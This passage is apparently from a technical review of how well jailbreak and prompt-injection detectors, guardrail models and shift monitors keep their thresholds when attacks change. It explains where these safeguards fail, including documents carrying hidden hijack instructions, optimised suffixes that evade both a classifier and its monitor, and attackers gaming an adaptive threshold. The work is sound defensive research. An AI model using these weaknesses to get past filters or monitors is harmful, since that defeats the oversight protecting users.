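The "optimal" threshold balances the two error rates. BERT's full coverage at the pessimistic threshold came with refusals of 59% of benign prompts.

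For Llama, the coverage and the test results are hard to reconcile. The threshold of 0.80 is the lowest score among 100 harmful prompts. If those prompts were i.i.d. draws, the chance that such a threshold misses 20% or more of harmful prompts is $0.8^{100}$, or about two in ten billion. The Gaussian fit is a more likely cause of the mismatch than chance. Llama's vectors have too many coordinates for a full fit, so Kezins and colleagues used one that ignores correlations between coordinates within each component. The coverage figures are exact for the fitted distribution, but they are unreliable for real prompts if the fit is poor.

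Even if a box passed verification, the guarantee would apply to vectors rather than text. Kezins and colleagues can't turn a failing vector back into a prompt, so they can't tell whether an attacker could produce it. Harmful prompts can also fall outside the boxes. For Llama, a single box contained only 23% of held-out harmful prompts, and several smaller boxes contained at most 28%. The boxes were built only from toxic language, so they don't cover other kinds of harm, such as help with weapons. Rewording a prompt changes its vector, and the method can't bound how far the vector moves because it verifies only the classifier's last layer.

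## Experiments that move a threshold to unseen attacks

The total-variation and likelihood-ratio bounds depend on the size of a shift, which developers seldom know. An experiment can measure the effect of one shift directly. A researcher tunes a detector on some attacks and tests it on others held out from tuning. Four studies from late 2025 and 2026 do this in different ways. Some change the classifier or the labelling policy along with the prompts, so a rise in missed attacks does not always mean that the threshold was poorly set.

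### Leaving out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested linear probes, simple classifiers that score a prompt from a language model's internal activations instead of its text. Fomin combined 18 public datasets into about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include plain requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, meaning instructions hidden in a document or tool output that an AI system reads. Fomin merged two password datasets, which left 17 datasets for testing.

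Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the prompts, splits them into five parts, and repeatedly trains on four and tests on the fifth, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on 16 datasets and tests on the remaining one. This follows the same logic as leaving out an attack family, but holds out a dataset instead.

Fomin measured performance mainly by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For all four language models, AUC was nearly perfect in cross-validation and clearly lower on datasets that the probe had not seen:

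| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

The third column may be slightly optimistic, because Fomin chose which layer of each model to read by its accuracy on the left-out datasets.

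Six datasets came with official test sets, so he could compare the Llama probe's accuracy on each one when it was included in training and when it was left out. The gap was 1.2 points for safeguard, a collection of injections, and 25.4 points for jayavibhav, another such collection, where accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. The two figures for each dataset come from different samples of it, so small gaps mean little.

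The type of attack did not predict how well the probe would do. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench but 43% of HarmBench when each was held out, although both consist largely of direct harmful requests. It caught 99% of InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of them. The false refusal rate ranged from 0.4% on a set of ordinary instructions to 17.4% on Enron emails.

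As with jailbreak templates, the result depends on how the datasets are grouped. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, the probe's catch rate on their prompts fell from 71% to 45%, because it could no longer draw on one dataset to catch prompts from the other.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe that recognises a prompt's source can often predict its label without having learned anything about attacks. For example, it might learn to classify text formatted like an Enron email as benign, which helps in cross-validation but is useless for a new dataset.

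Fomin confirmed that the activations contain information about which dataset a prompt came from. A second classifier, trained to identify the dataset, was right 89.1% of the time on raw activations and 96.6% of the time on features from a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as many features, with only a few active at once. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time.

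This does not prove that the probe relies on the source. Fomin found that 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted autoencoder features had weights that depended strongly on a single dataset being in the training data. Removing those 14 features changed AUC on the left-out datasets by only 0.1 points, and he does not claim that they cause the gap. Single-class datasets do not fully explain the gap either, because it was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mix attacks and benign prompts.

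Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, including several ways of reweighting the training prompts and a method that trains the probe to hide the source dataset from a classifier. They changed overall performance on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Deleting the 16 directions in activation space that best predict the dataset gave the worst result. It raised accuracy by 21.4 points on a set of email injections but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify a dataset also seem to carry some information about attacks. Fomin's search over settings was limited, and a better-tuned remedy might work better.

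### Why a good ranking does not keep a threshold in place

Ignoring ties, AUC is

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Pr\big(s(X_{\text{harmful}})>s(X_{\text{benign}})\big).$$

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. In the toy example from the first section, the harmful prompt scores higher in 93 of the 100 pairs, so AUC is 0.93. Suppose a new style of writing halves every score. The order and the AUC stay the same, but the highest harmful score is now 0.495. At a threshold of 0.50, the missed-attack rate therefore rises from 20% to 100%. Moving the threshold to 0.25 would restore the old result exactly, but the developer would first have to notice the change.

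AUC can also fall while the missed-attack rate stays the same. This happens when benign scores rise and harmful scores do not change, which causes more false refusals.

AUC also averages over all thresholds, including many that no developer would use. At a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's Llama probe caught 71% of jailbreaks from left-out datasets and refused 6.8% of benign prompts. At a threshold where it refused only 0.4% of benign prompts, it caught 20% of the jailbreaks.

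The best threshold in his experiment ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. He defined "best" by the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of refusals that were correct. F1 depends on how common attacks are, and this exaggerates the range. BIPIA, one of the two datasets with a best threshold of 0.01, is 95% malicious here, so refusing everything in it would give an F1 of about 0.98. But the other, deepset, is only 37% malicious, and its F1 was 8 points lower at the default threshold of 0.5 than at 0.01.

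The AUC of 0.912 can reflect differences in score level between datasets as well as ranking errors within them, because Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 rounds and each round used a different probe. Suppose that in one left-out dataset all attacks score 0.9 and all benign prompts 0.6, and in another of the same size they score 0.5 and 0.2. The ranking within each dataset is perfect, but the pooled AUC is 0.75 because attacks from the second dataset score below benign prompts from the first. Some of the drop from 0.996 may therefore come from whole datasets scoring higher or lower. But ranking also failed within some datasets, since AUC inside the six mixed ones ranged from 0.994 for safeguard down to 0.655 for BIPIA.

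### Newly written prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 he wrote for the study. Guardrail models are language models trained to judge whether a prompt is safe. Young read the verdicts from the models' text output, so there was no threshold to adjust. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while that of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%.

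The two sets have very different proportions of attacks. The new set has 135 prompts labelled "refuse" and 10 labelled "allow". Some of Young's totals disagree with each other, but his accuracy figures fit a public set of about 800 attacks and 500 benign prompts. A model that allows nearly every prompt would get about 38% of the public set right but only 7% of the new one, even if it is equally bad at spotting attacks in both.

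Young reports each model's overall accuracy on harmful and on benign prompts, and this is enough to estimate how many attacks it refused in each set. The estimates are ranges because he does not say how the models did on the ten benign new prompts:

| Guardrail model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Attacks refused, public | Attacks refused, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
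| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard did decline on this measure, as its missed-attack rate rose from about 10% to at least 64%. LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy but refused about the same share of attacks in both sets. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which Young describes as the best at generalising, was consistent but poor, refusing about half of the attacks in each set. It also got a third of the benign prompts wrong.

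Sampling error matters more for the small gaps than for the large one. Qwen3Guard was right on 49 of the 145 new prompts, which gives a 95% interval of about 26% to 42%. Granite's interval is about 41% to 58%, which includes its accuracy on the public prompts. These intervals treat the prompts as independent, but the new prompts fall into a few categories, one with 47 prompts. A correlation of 0.1 within categories would widen Qwen3Guard's margin from about 8 points to 14, which is still far too small to explain its 57-point drop.

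Young suggests that the drop may come from contamination, meaning that the models' training data included the public prompts, but a change in difficulty could also cause it. Most of the new prompts put a request in a professional setting, such as academic research or a corporate security test, while many of the public ones ask for something openly harmful. Some of the new prompts are hardly attacks. One asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and another asks on behalf of an apprentice locksmith how lockpicking works. A third asks a shop for a late refund because the customer's grandmother has died. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guardrail trained to detect dangerous content would probably not refuse the refund request.

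Young's error rates by category also point towards difficulty. Across models, the error rate was between 9% and 28% on JailbreakBench, a public set of mostly direct requests, but about 55% on two collections of jailbreaks that were also public, so being public did not make those prompts easy. On the new prompts with a business framing, it was 97%. Contamination may still have raised Qwen3Guard's score on the public set, and Young acknowledges that his data cannot settle whether it did. A better test would use newly written prompts of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones. Twenty of his prompts come close (ten direct requests for dangerous help and ten blunt attempts to override instructions), but his table of errors by category leaves them out.

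### A frozen threshold

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, kept each detector and its threshold fixed and changed only the prompts. The study covers three released prompt-injection detectors (ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2) and a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, used as a judge. Biswas set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on 399 benign prompts from deepset, so that it refused about 1% of them. Under this frozen-threshold protocol, the same threshold applies to every other set of prompts without retuning.

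Biswas set the thresholds using only benign prompts, so they count as fixed in advance. They are not very precise, though, because only about four of the 399 prompts lie above each one.

The test sets contain direct injections from deepset itself, jailbreaks, and documents with an injected instruction at the end. Sixty of the documents carry harmful content such as scams. Another 150 carry what Biswas calls hijacks, which change the model's task without asking for anything harmful, for instance by making it reply in emoji or in code. The missed-attack rates were:

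| Detector | Threshold | Direct injections | Jailbreaks | Harmful content in documents | Hijacks in documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.028 | 54.8% | 13.6% | 65.0% | 69.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 0.004 | 53.2% | 1.0% | 21.7% | 69.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 0.021 | 83.7% | 8.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | not reported | 31.2% | 8.1% | 46.7% | 80.5% |

The detectors missed many attacks even without a shift, and they did better on jailbreaks than on direct injections from the source used to set the threshold. All four did worst, or tied for worst, on hijacks. The larger Prompt-Guard missed fewer attacks in documents with harmful content than among direct injections, but it refused 14.5% of benign documents, far above the intended 1%, and ProtectAI-v2 refused 39.7%. On NotInject, a set of benign prompts full of words typical of injections, the three released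 detectors refused between 13% and 46%.

Biswas also measured how confident the detectors were when they missed an attack. If a detector gives an attack a probability $p$ of being malicious, its confidence that the prompt is safe is $1-p$. The average confidence across missed attacks was between 0.99 and 1.00 under every shift, wherever there were enough misses to calculate it.

Most of that result follows from the thresholds. A missed attack has a score below the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.004 the confidence must be above 0.996. Biswas points this out and adds that the average score of the missed attacks was below the threshold by a factor of 2 to 30.

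The average score over all attacks, caught and missed, is more informative, and it can be calculated from the study's calibration errors. The larger Prompt-Guard averaged 0.94 on jailbreaks, 0.23 on direct injections, 0.09 on harmful content in documents and 0.003 on hijacks. ProtectAI-v2 averaged 0.83, 0.41, 0.24 and 0.15 respectively. Confidence therefore did change with the type of attack. The larger Prompt-Guard caught 78% of the documents with harmful content only because its threshold was extremely low.

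A controlled test suggests one reason for the change in ProtectAI-v2. An instruction without harmful wording scored 0.52 on average when it stood alone and 0.07 inside a document. The score fell to 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text around the instruction but was 0.60 with the same amount of meaningless padding, so the drop came from the coherent text and not from length alone.

Without any detector, about 41% of the injections worked on Qwen2.5-7B, and the injections that a detector had missed worked about as often as those it had caught.

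### Would a better threshold have helped?

To find out, Biswas set a new threshold for each released detector on the benign documents themselves, again aiming to refuse 1% of them. The published results are:

| Detector and attack | Missed, frozen threshold | Benign documents refused, frozen threshold | Missed, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2, harmful content | 65.0% | 39.7% | 98.3% |
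| ProtectAI-v2, hijacks | 69.3% | 39.7% | 99.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 86M, harmful content | 21.7% | 14.5% | 68.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 86M, hijacks | 69.3% | 14.5% | 96.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 22M, hijacks | 96.7% | 2.7% | 100% |

The new thresholds restored the false-refusal rate but raised the missed-attack rate. ProtectAI-v2 had an AUC of only 0.42 to 0.44 on these documents, so benign documents tended to score higher than attacked ones. No threshold can make such scores useful for detection, and the frozen threshold looked better only because it refused so many benign documents.

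The judge's AUC was only slightly lower on hijacks (0.909) than on direct injections (0.960), but its missed-attack rate rose from 31.2% to 80.5%. It refused only 0.1% of benign documents, so there was room to make the threshold stricter. Biswas concludes that only the threshold was at fault. This is plausible, but the study does not report how many hijacks the judge would catch with a new threshold. A judge with an AUC of 0.909 might catch only a quarter of attacks at a false-refusal rate of 1%.

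The choice of benign prompts also greatly affects how much a detector misses. Biswas set four thresholds for the larger Prompt-Guard, each to refuse 1% of a different benign set. On the same 60 documents with harmful content, the detector missed 22% with the threshold from deepset, 68% with the one from benign documents, 85% with the one from the jailbreak dataset's benign prompts, and 100% with the one from NotInject.

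All 210 injected documents come from BIPIA, 30 for each of seven kinds of instruction, so the published intervals are probably too narrow. Biswas also removed several of BIPIA's categories after an early run, reasoning that they contained ordinary requests, such as asking for a book recommendation, that a detector should not flag.

### Thresholds for the parts of a tool call

AI agents act by calling tools, and each call has several fields, such as the recipient and body of an email. Text from an incoming message may reasonably influence the body of a reply, but if it changes the recipient, the agent may send private data to an attacker. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied thresholds for blocking individual fields. Their system scores each field by how much more it resembles the untrusted text than the user's request, and blocks fields that score above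 the threshold.

The experiment compared aggregate control, which covers the whole call, with per-field control, which covers each type of field separately. Aggregate control limits the average share of fields that an attacker has changed and the system has let through. Target fields, such as recipients and payment accounts, make up only about 12% of all fields, so the average can be 1% even when the rate among target fields is 8%. Per-field control runs conformal risk control separately for each type of field, much like a separate guarantee for each attack family.

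To test transfer, Rahman and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark with four suites of tools for banking, office work, Slack messages and travel. They set thresholds on three suites and tested them on the fourth, for each of six language models, which makes 24 conditions. The limit was 2% of target fields:

| Method | Conditions within the limit | Worst rate | Benign fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
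| Per-field conformal control | 24 of 24 | 1.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed threshold for each type of field | 19 of 24 | 3.8% | 33.0% |
| One fixed threshold for all fields | 14 of 24 | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Aggregate conformal control | 12 of 24 | 5.0% | 38.6% |

Per-field control was also the strictest method, but strictness alone does not explain its success. Aggregate control interfered with nearly as many benign fields and still exceeded the limit in half of the conditions. The comparison is uneven, however, because according to the general description of the experiments, Rahman and colleagues gave aggregate control a 10% budget for the whole call and then judged it by the 2% limit on target fields.

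The 24 conditions contain only four different suites. Even if those four were a random sample of possible suites, from success on all four we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the method exceeds its limit on at most 53% of new suites. Rahman and colleagues say the conformal guarantee does not extend to the unseen suite, and they report the result as an observation.

The controlled rate is also not quite a missed-attack rate, because its denominator includes target fields that nobody attacked. In the experiments, attackers had targeted 85–94% of the fields, so the difference is small. But in a service where attackers target 1% of them, a system that blocked nothing would stay within the 2% limit.

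The frozen per-field thresholds seem to have succeeded partly by being stricter than necessary. In a separate test with eight changes of model or attack, they met the limit every time, while thresholds recalibrated on the new data met it only 97.5% of the time. The researchers also applied all decisions to recordings of earlier agent runs, so they could not see whether a blocked agent would have found another way to finish its task.

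### When the detector's main cue disappears

Rahman and colleagues' detectors depend heavily on copied text. If an injected message contains an attacker's account number and the same number appears in the payment field, the overlap is easy to measure. In another test, they removed the attacker's exact text from what the detector could compare, and the AUC for target fields fell from 0.76 to 0.39, worse than chance.

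A single threshold frozen before the change let through 4.8% of target fields on average and 60% in the worst case, against a limit of 2%. Per-field control let through only 0.04%, but Rahman and colleagues had recalibrated it on the new attacks, so this test does not show how a frozen per-field threshold would have done. The recalibrated version also blocked or changed 84% of benign fields. Because the score no longer separated attacks from ordinary values, it could stay within its limit only by blocking almost everything.

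Better scores interfered with fewer benign fields, though AUC was a poor guide to how many fewer. One score with an AUC of 0.74 still interfered with 77% of benign fields, while another with an AUC of 0.76 interfered with 38%. However, the second score compares each run with a copy without the attack, which a developer would not have in deployment.

### Separating the threshold from the classifier

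The four designs hold different things fixed:

| Study | New in the test | Held fixed | What the result mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fomin | A whole dataset | The training method and, for accuracy, the 0.5 threshold | The classifier |
| Young | Newly written prompts | The model and its built-in verdict | The classifier, mixed with a change in labels and difficulty |
| Biswas | The type of attack and the text around it | The detector and the threshold | The threshold, with a check on the classifier |
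| Rahman and colleagues | A suite of tools, or attacks without copied text | The scoring rule and, in most tests, the thresholds | The thresholds and how they group fields |

A classifier can miss new attacks because its threshold is in the wrong place or because its scores don't separate attacks from harmless prompts well enough. Telling these causes apart requires results for both the frozen threshold and one reset to the same false-refusal rate on the new prompts, and only Biswas reports both. If the reset threshold catches the attacks, the old one was in the wrong place. If it still misses them, as with the released detectors on documents, the developer needs a better classifier. Fomin's results suggest both causes, since the best threshold differs between datasets and the AUC within one dataset is 0.655. In the test without copied text, Rahman and colleagues found that the misses were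 mostly due to the scores.

In all four studies, results on familiar attacks poorly predicted results on new ones, and the size of the change depended on the detector and the attack. At the same threshold, the larger Prompt-Guard missed 1% of jailbreaks and 69% of hijacks. One of Fomin's probes caught almost all the InjecAgent prompts, while another caught none. These results don't contradict the theorems, because the experiments deliberately broke the exchangeability assumption.

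The experiments also agree that keeping missed attacks low after a shift means interfering with many benign inputs. Per-field control kept missed attacks under 2% on unseen tools but interfered with 42% of benign fields. ProtectAI-v2 refused 40% of benign documents and still missed two thirds of the attacks. Young's new set has only ten benign prompts, too few to measure this effect.

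## Thresholds on user traffic

User traffic reveals more about false refusals than about missed attacks, because refused prompts are recorded while a missed attack looks like any other answered prompt. The evidence also depends on how researchers used the traffic. In a replay, they run a filter over old logs. In a shadow deployment, the filter scores live traffic without blocking anything. Refusals reach people only in a live deployment, where users may complain and attackers may try something else.

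### A false-refusal budget that does not transfer

Biswas's thresholds were set to refuse 1% of one benign set, but they often refused far more of other benign sets. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a false-refusal budget carries over from curated prompts to real chats. They ran five jailbreak detectors with each of four open-weight chat models, for 20 combinations. Four of the detectors read a language model's activations or gradients, and the fifth, windowed perplexity, measures how unusual the text is.

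Each threshold was set to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a set of written instructions. The thresholds were then tested on 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, both collections of real users' prompts. On each collection, 19 of the 20 combinations flagged more than 5% of the prompts. The detector MTK, which compares a prompt with stored benign and malicious examples at each layer of the model, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts.

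The chance error from setting a threshold on only 200 prompts explains little of this. If those prompts were exchangeable with real chats, the measured rate would stay below about 9% in 95% of cases, but 16 of the 20 rates on ToxicChat were higher. More Dolly prompts would not have helped, because Dolly prompts score lower than real chats. For MTK and the linear-probe detector, some Dolly prompts also served as the benign examples that define the score.

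New thresholds set on ToxicChat brought the false-refusal rate back to around 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. The linear probe on Llama-2 had caught 95.4% with the Dolly threshold and caught 70.5% with the new one. The table gives the range over the four chat models, with detection averaged over twelve families of published jailbreaks:

| Detector | ToxicChat prompts flagged, 5% budget set on Dolly | Attacks caught, 5% budget set on ToxicChat | Attacks caught, 1% budget set on ToxicChat |
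|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6–27.2% | 55.4–74.2% | 12.5–36.9% |
| Linear probe | 12.4–19.8% | 40.3–70.5% | 18.8–41.6% |
| GradSafe | 7.8–30.4% | 35.0–69.7% | 17.8–22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6–9.8% | 8.5–52.9% | 0.8–26.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 12.2–17.4% | 12.1–25.2% | 8.5–17.1% |

At the 1% budget, every detector missed more than half of the attacks on average, although MTK had an AUC of 0.962 on Llama-3. The detection rate within a single attack family can also change sharply with the threshold, which is not visible in the averages. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUC of 0.942 for SAA, a family of attacks that end in an optimised suffix. It caught 11.4% of these attacks when it flagged 27 of the 500 benign test prompts, and all of them when it flagged 38. The SAA prompts have almost the same score, so a small change in the threshold can move it past the whole group.

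Tehabsim and colleagues also tried to close the gap by replacing 200 of MTK's 800 malicious examples with prompts structured like SAA attacks. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average detection of the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer who adds training examples for one family therefore has to measure detection of all the others again.

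Only the benign prompts in this study came from users, so the detection figures do not estimate how many real attacks the detectors would miss. An automatic process labelled the WildChat prompts as benign, so some may have been attacks, but removing prompts with obvious jailbreak wording had little effect on the results.

### Refusals in Claude's traffic

Anthropic's refusal budgets transferred better to user traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set two classifier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. The budget probably transferred because WildChat, like production traffic, consists of real chats. The classifiers also cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few users ask about.

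Cunningham and colleagues' final system uses a linear probe on every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. In a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. They contrast this with the 0.38% that the original *Constitutional Classifiers* reported, but the older figure counts additional refused conversations, each of which can contain many queries. The newer study's own version of the previous generation refused 0.073% of production queries, so the like-for-like improvement is much smaller. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system's main advantage is that it needs 3.5% of the previous generation's extra computation.

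The evidence on missed attacks comes from red-teamers, who found one high-risk vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The previous generation had 13 in 695,000 attempts. If both systems had the same underlying rate and the attempts were independent, a split at least this favourable to the final system would still occur about 15% of the time.

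These rates also don't measure how often attacks are missed, because an attacker can use one such vulnerability for many requests. They depend on who is searching. For an earlier two-stage version, participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no attack that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with automated tools and considerable effort.

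### Noticing a change in the scores

A developer without labels can still watch whether the scores change. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that stores the first $w$ scores as a reference and compares them with the latest $w$. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$D_t=\sup_\tau\big|\hat F_{\text{recent}}(\tau)-\hat F_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\big|,$$

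where each $\hat F$ gives the share of scores at or below $\tau$. In other words, $D_t$ is the largest change, over all possible thresholds, in the share of prompts that pass the filter.

The monitor raises an alarm when $D_t$ exceeds a limit. Because it checks after every prompt, a limit designed for a single check would cause too many false alarms. Leong therefore ran 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest $D_t$ in each, and set the limit at the 97th percentile of these maxima. The monitor then raised a false alarm on 2.0% to 9.5% of control streams of 500 harmless prompts, depending on the classifier. The control prompts overlapped with those used to set the limit, so the rate on new traffic could be higher.

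In the main experiment, each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 that were mostly harmful, such as paraphrased requests, jailbreaks and prompts with optimised suffixes. Leong combined four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window sizes and 20 random seeds into 800 runs. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every run. In 694 runs (86.8%), the alarm came after the change and the monitor raised none on the matching control stream. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. Averages for each pairing of classifier and kind of change ranged from 23.5 prompts for a fine-tuned DeBERTa model on jailbreaks to 93.9 for Llama Guard on prompts in Singlish.

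Real traffic rarely turns from harmless to harmful all at once. In a simulation where changed prompts made up a constant share of the stream, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor detected the change in at least 80% of runs only when that share reached 20%. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate at 4%, with a delay of about 930 prompts. But when Leong tested CUSUM on varied benign traffic, its false-alarm rate was close to 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and the cause of the difference is unknown. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the stream included code, creative writing and other chats, and fell to 2.6% after recalibration on the same mixture.

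The monitor can also miss attacks designed to fool the classifier it tracks. Leong tested the monitor on DeBERTa's scores with 22 prompts whose suffixes were optimised to make DeBERTa score them as safe. It failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs, because most scored about 0.01, like harmless prompts. A second classifier can expose some of these attacks. In a larger set of 49 attacks that DeBERTa missed, Llama Guard's score differed enough to raise an alarm for 37.

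### Reweighting after an alarm

After an alarm, Leong's system tried to adapt with weighted conformal prediction, a method from Tibshirani and colleagues. The method gives each prompt a set of plausible labels that should contain the true label 90% of the time. The new prompts have no labels, so the system estimates each calibration prompt's weight from how closely it resembles them.

Leong tested reweighting with four classifiers and three kinds of change. The change had pushed coverage below 90% in 11 of the 12 combinations, and reweighting restored it in only one of those 11. For Llama Guard on paraphrased requests, reweighting raised coverage from 17.5% to 19%.

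In nine combinations, the weights had no effect. The system estimated them with a logistic regression trained to distinguish old prompts from new ones. The classifiers' embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and the regression separated the two groups perfectly. Every calibration prompt therefore received the same minimum weight, which left the calibration set unchanged. The effective sample size was at its maximum of 300, which would normally be a good sign. Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised coverage on jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not repeat this for the other changes.

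The test was also harder than the cases the theory covers. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the share of harmful prompts changed along with the wording. Even exact weights on harmless prompts would not show how a classifier scores harmful ones.

### Updating the threshold after each error

A developer who does learn about errors can adjust the threshold continually. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a rule for prediction sets that also works for refusals. Let $\alpha$ be the target missed-attack rate and $\alpha_t$ a working level that changes over time. For each attack $t$ in a sequence:

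1. The system sets its threshold so that a share $\alpha_t$ of the calibration attacks would get through. If $\alpha_t$ is below 0 it refuses everything, and if $\alpha_t$ is above 1 it answers everything.
2. The attack arrives, and the developer learns whether the system missed it ($\mathrm{err}_t=1$) or refused it ($\mathrm{err}_t=0$).
3. The level changes to $\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$, where $\gamma$ is the step size.

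With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.00475 and a refusal raises it by 0.00025, so 19 refused attacks offset one miss. A larger step size adapts faster but makes the threshold fluctuate more.

The level always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Each step is smaller than $\gamma$, so a step that takes the level below 0 still leaves it above $-\gamma$. Below 0, the system refuses everything, so no miss can occur and the level must rise again. The same argument applies above 1.

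To bound the average error, add up the updates from $t=1$ to $T$. Each intermediate level appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so all of them cancel:

$$\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1=\sum_{t=1}^T\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)=\gamma T\,(\alpha-\overline{\mathrm{err}}_T),$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{err}}_T$ is the share of the $T$ attacks that the system missed. Dividing by $\gamma T$ and using the limits on the level gives

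$$\big|\overline{\mathrm{err}}_T-\alpha\big|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

The proof assumes nothing about where the attacks come from, so the bound holds for any sequence of attacks, even if attackers know the threshold. With $T=10{,}000$, $\gamma=0.005$ and $\alpha_1=0.05$, the margin is $0.955/50$, or about 1.9 percentage points.

Most of that margin is on the safe side, below the target. The missed-attack rate exceeds the target only if the level ends below its starting point, and the level can fall by at most $0.05+0.005$. The rate is therefore at most $0.055/50=0.0011$, or 0.11 percentage points, above the target, which makes it 5.11%. It can be as low as 3.1% if the level ends near its maximum.

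### Clustered errors and missing labels

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual conformal one, because it holds only on average over the stream. A 5% average miss rate allows long runs of misses. Suppose an attacker first sends 1,000 crude prompts that the system refuses. The level rises from 0.05 to 0.30, which loosens the threshold. The attacker can then get up to 64 prompts through in a row, if they score low enough, before the level drops below 0 and the system refuses everything. The missed-attack rate over all 1,064 prompts is 6.0%, within the bound for a sequence of that length.

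The rule's second weakness is that it depends on a record of every miss. Gibbs and Candès tested it on forecasts of stock volatility, where the true value soon becomes available from market data. A chat service has no comparable source for the attacks it missed. If its staff discover one missed attack in ten, and the rest pass as ordinary chats that never enter the sequence, the rule keeps the recorded miss rate near 5% while the true rate is about 34%. Out of 1,000 attacks, the system would refuse 655 and miss 345, and the staff would record about 35 of those misses.

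The developer could instead apply the rule to all prompts and count every refusal as an error. This needs no labels and keeps the overall refusal rate near a chosen target. But a wave of attacks would also raise the refusal rate, and the rule would then loosen the threshold.

### Filters over several months

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) replayed 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Its missed-attack rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months.

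Retraining the detector every week on its own predicted labels lowered its overall missed-attack rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-refusal rate of 0.1%. Only the first month had human labels. This works as long as new jailbreaks resemble old ones closely enough for the detector to recognise most of them. If it misses an entirely new kind, it labels those attacks "benign" in the next training set.

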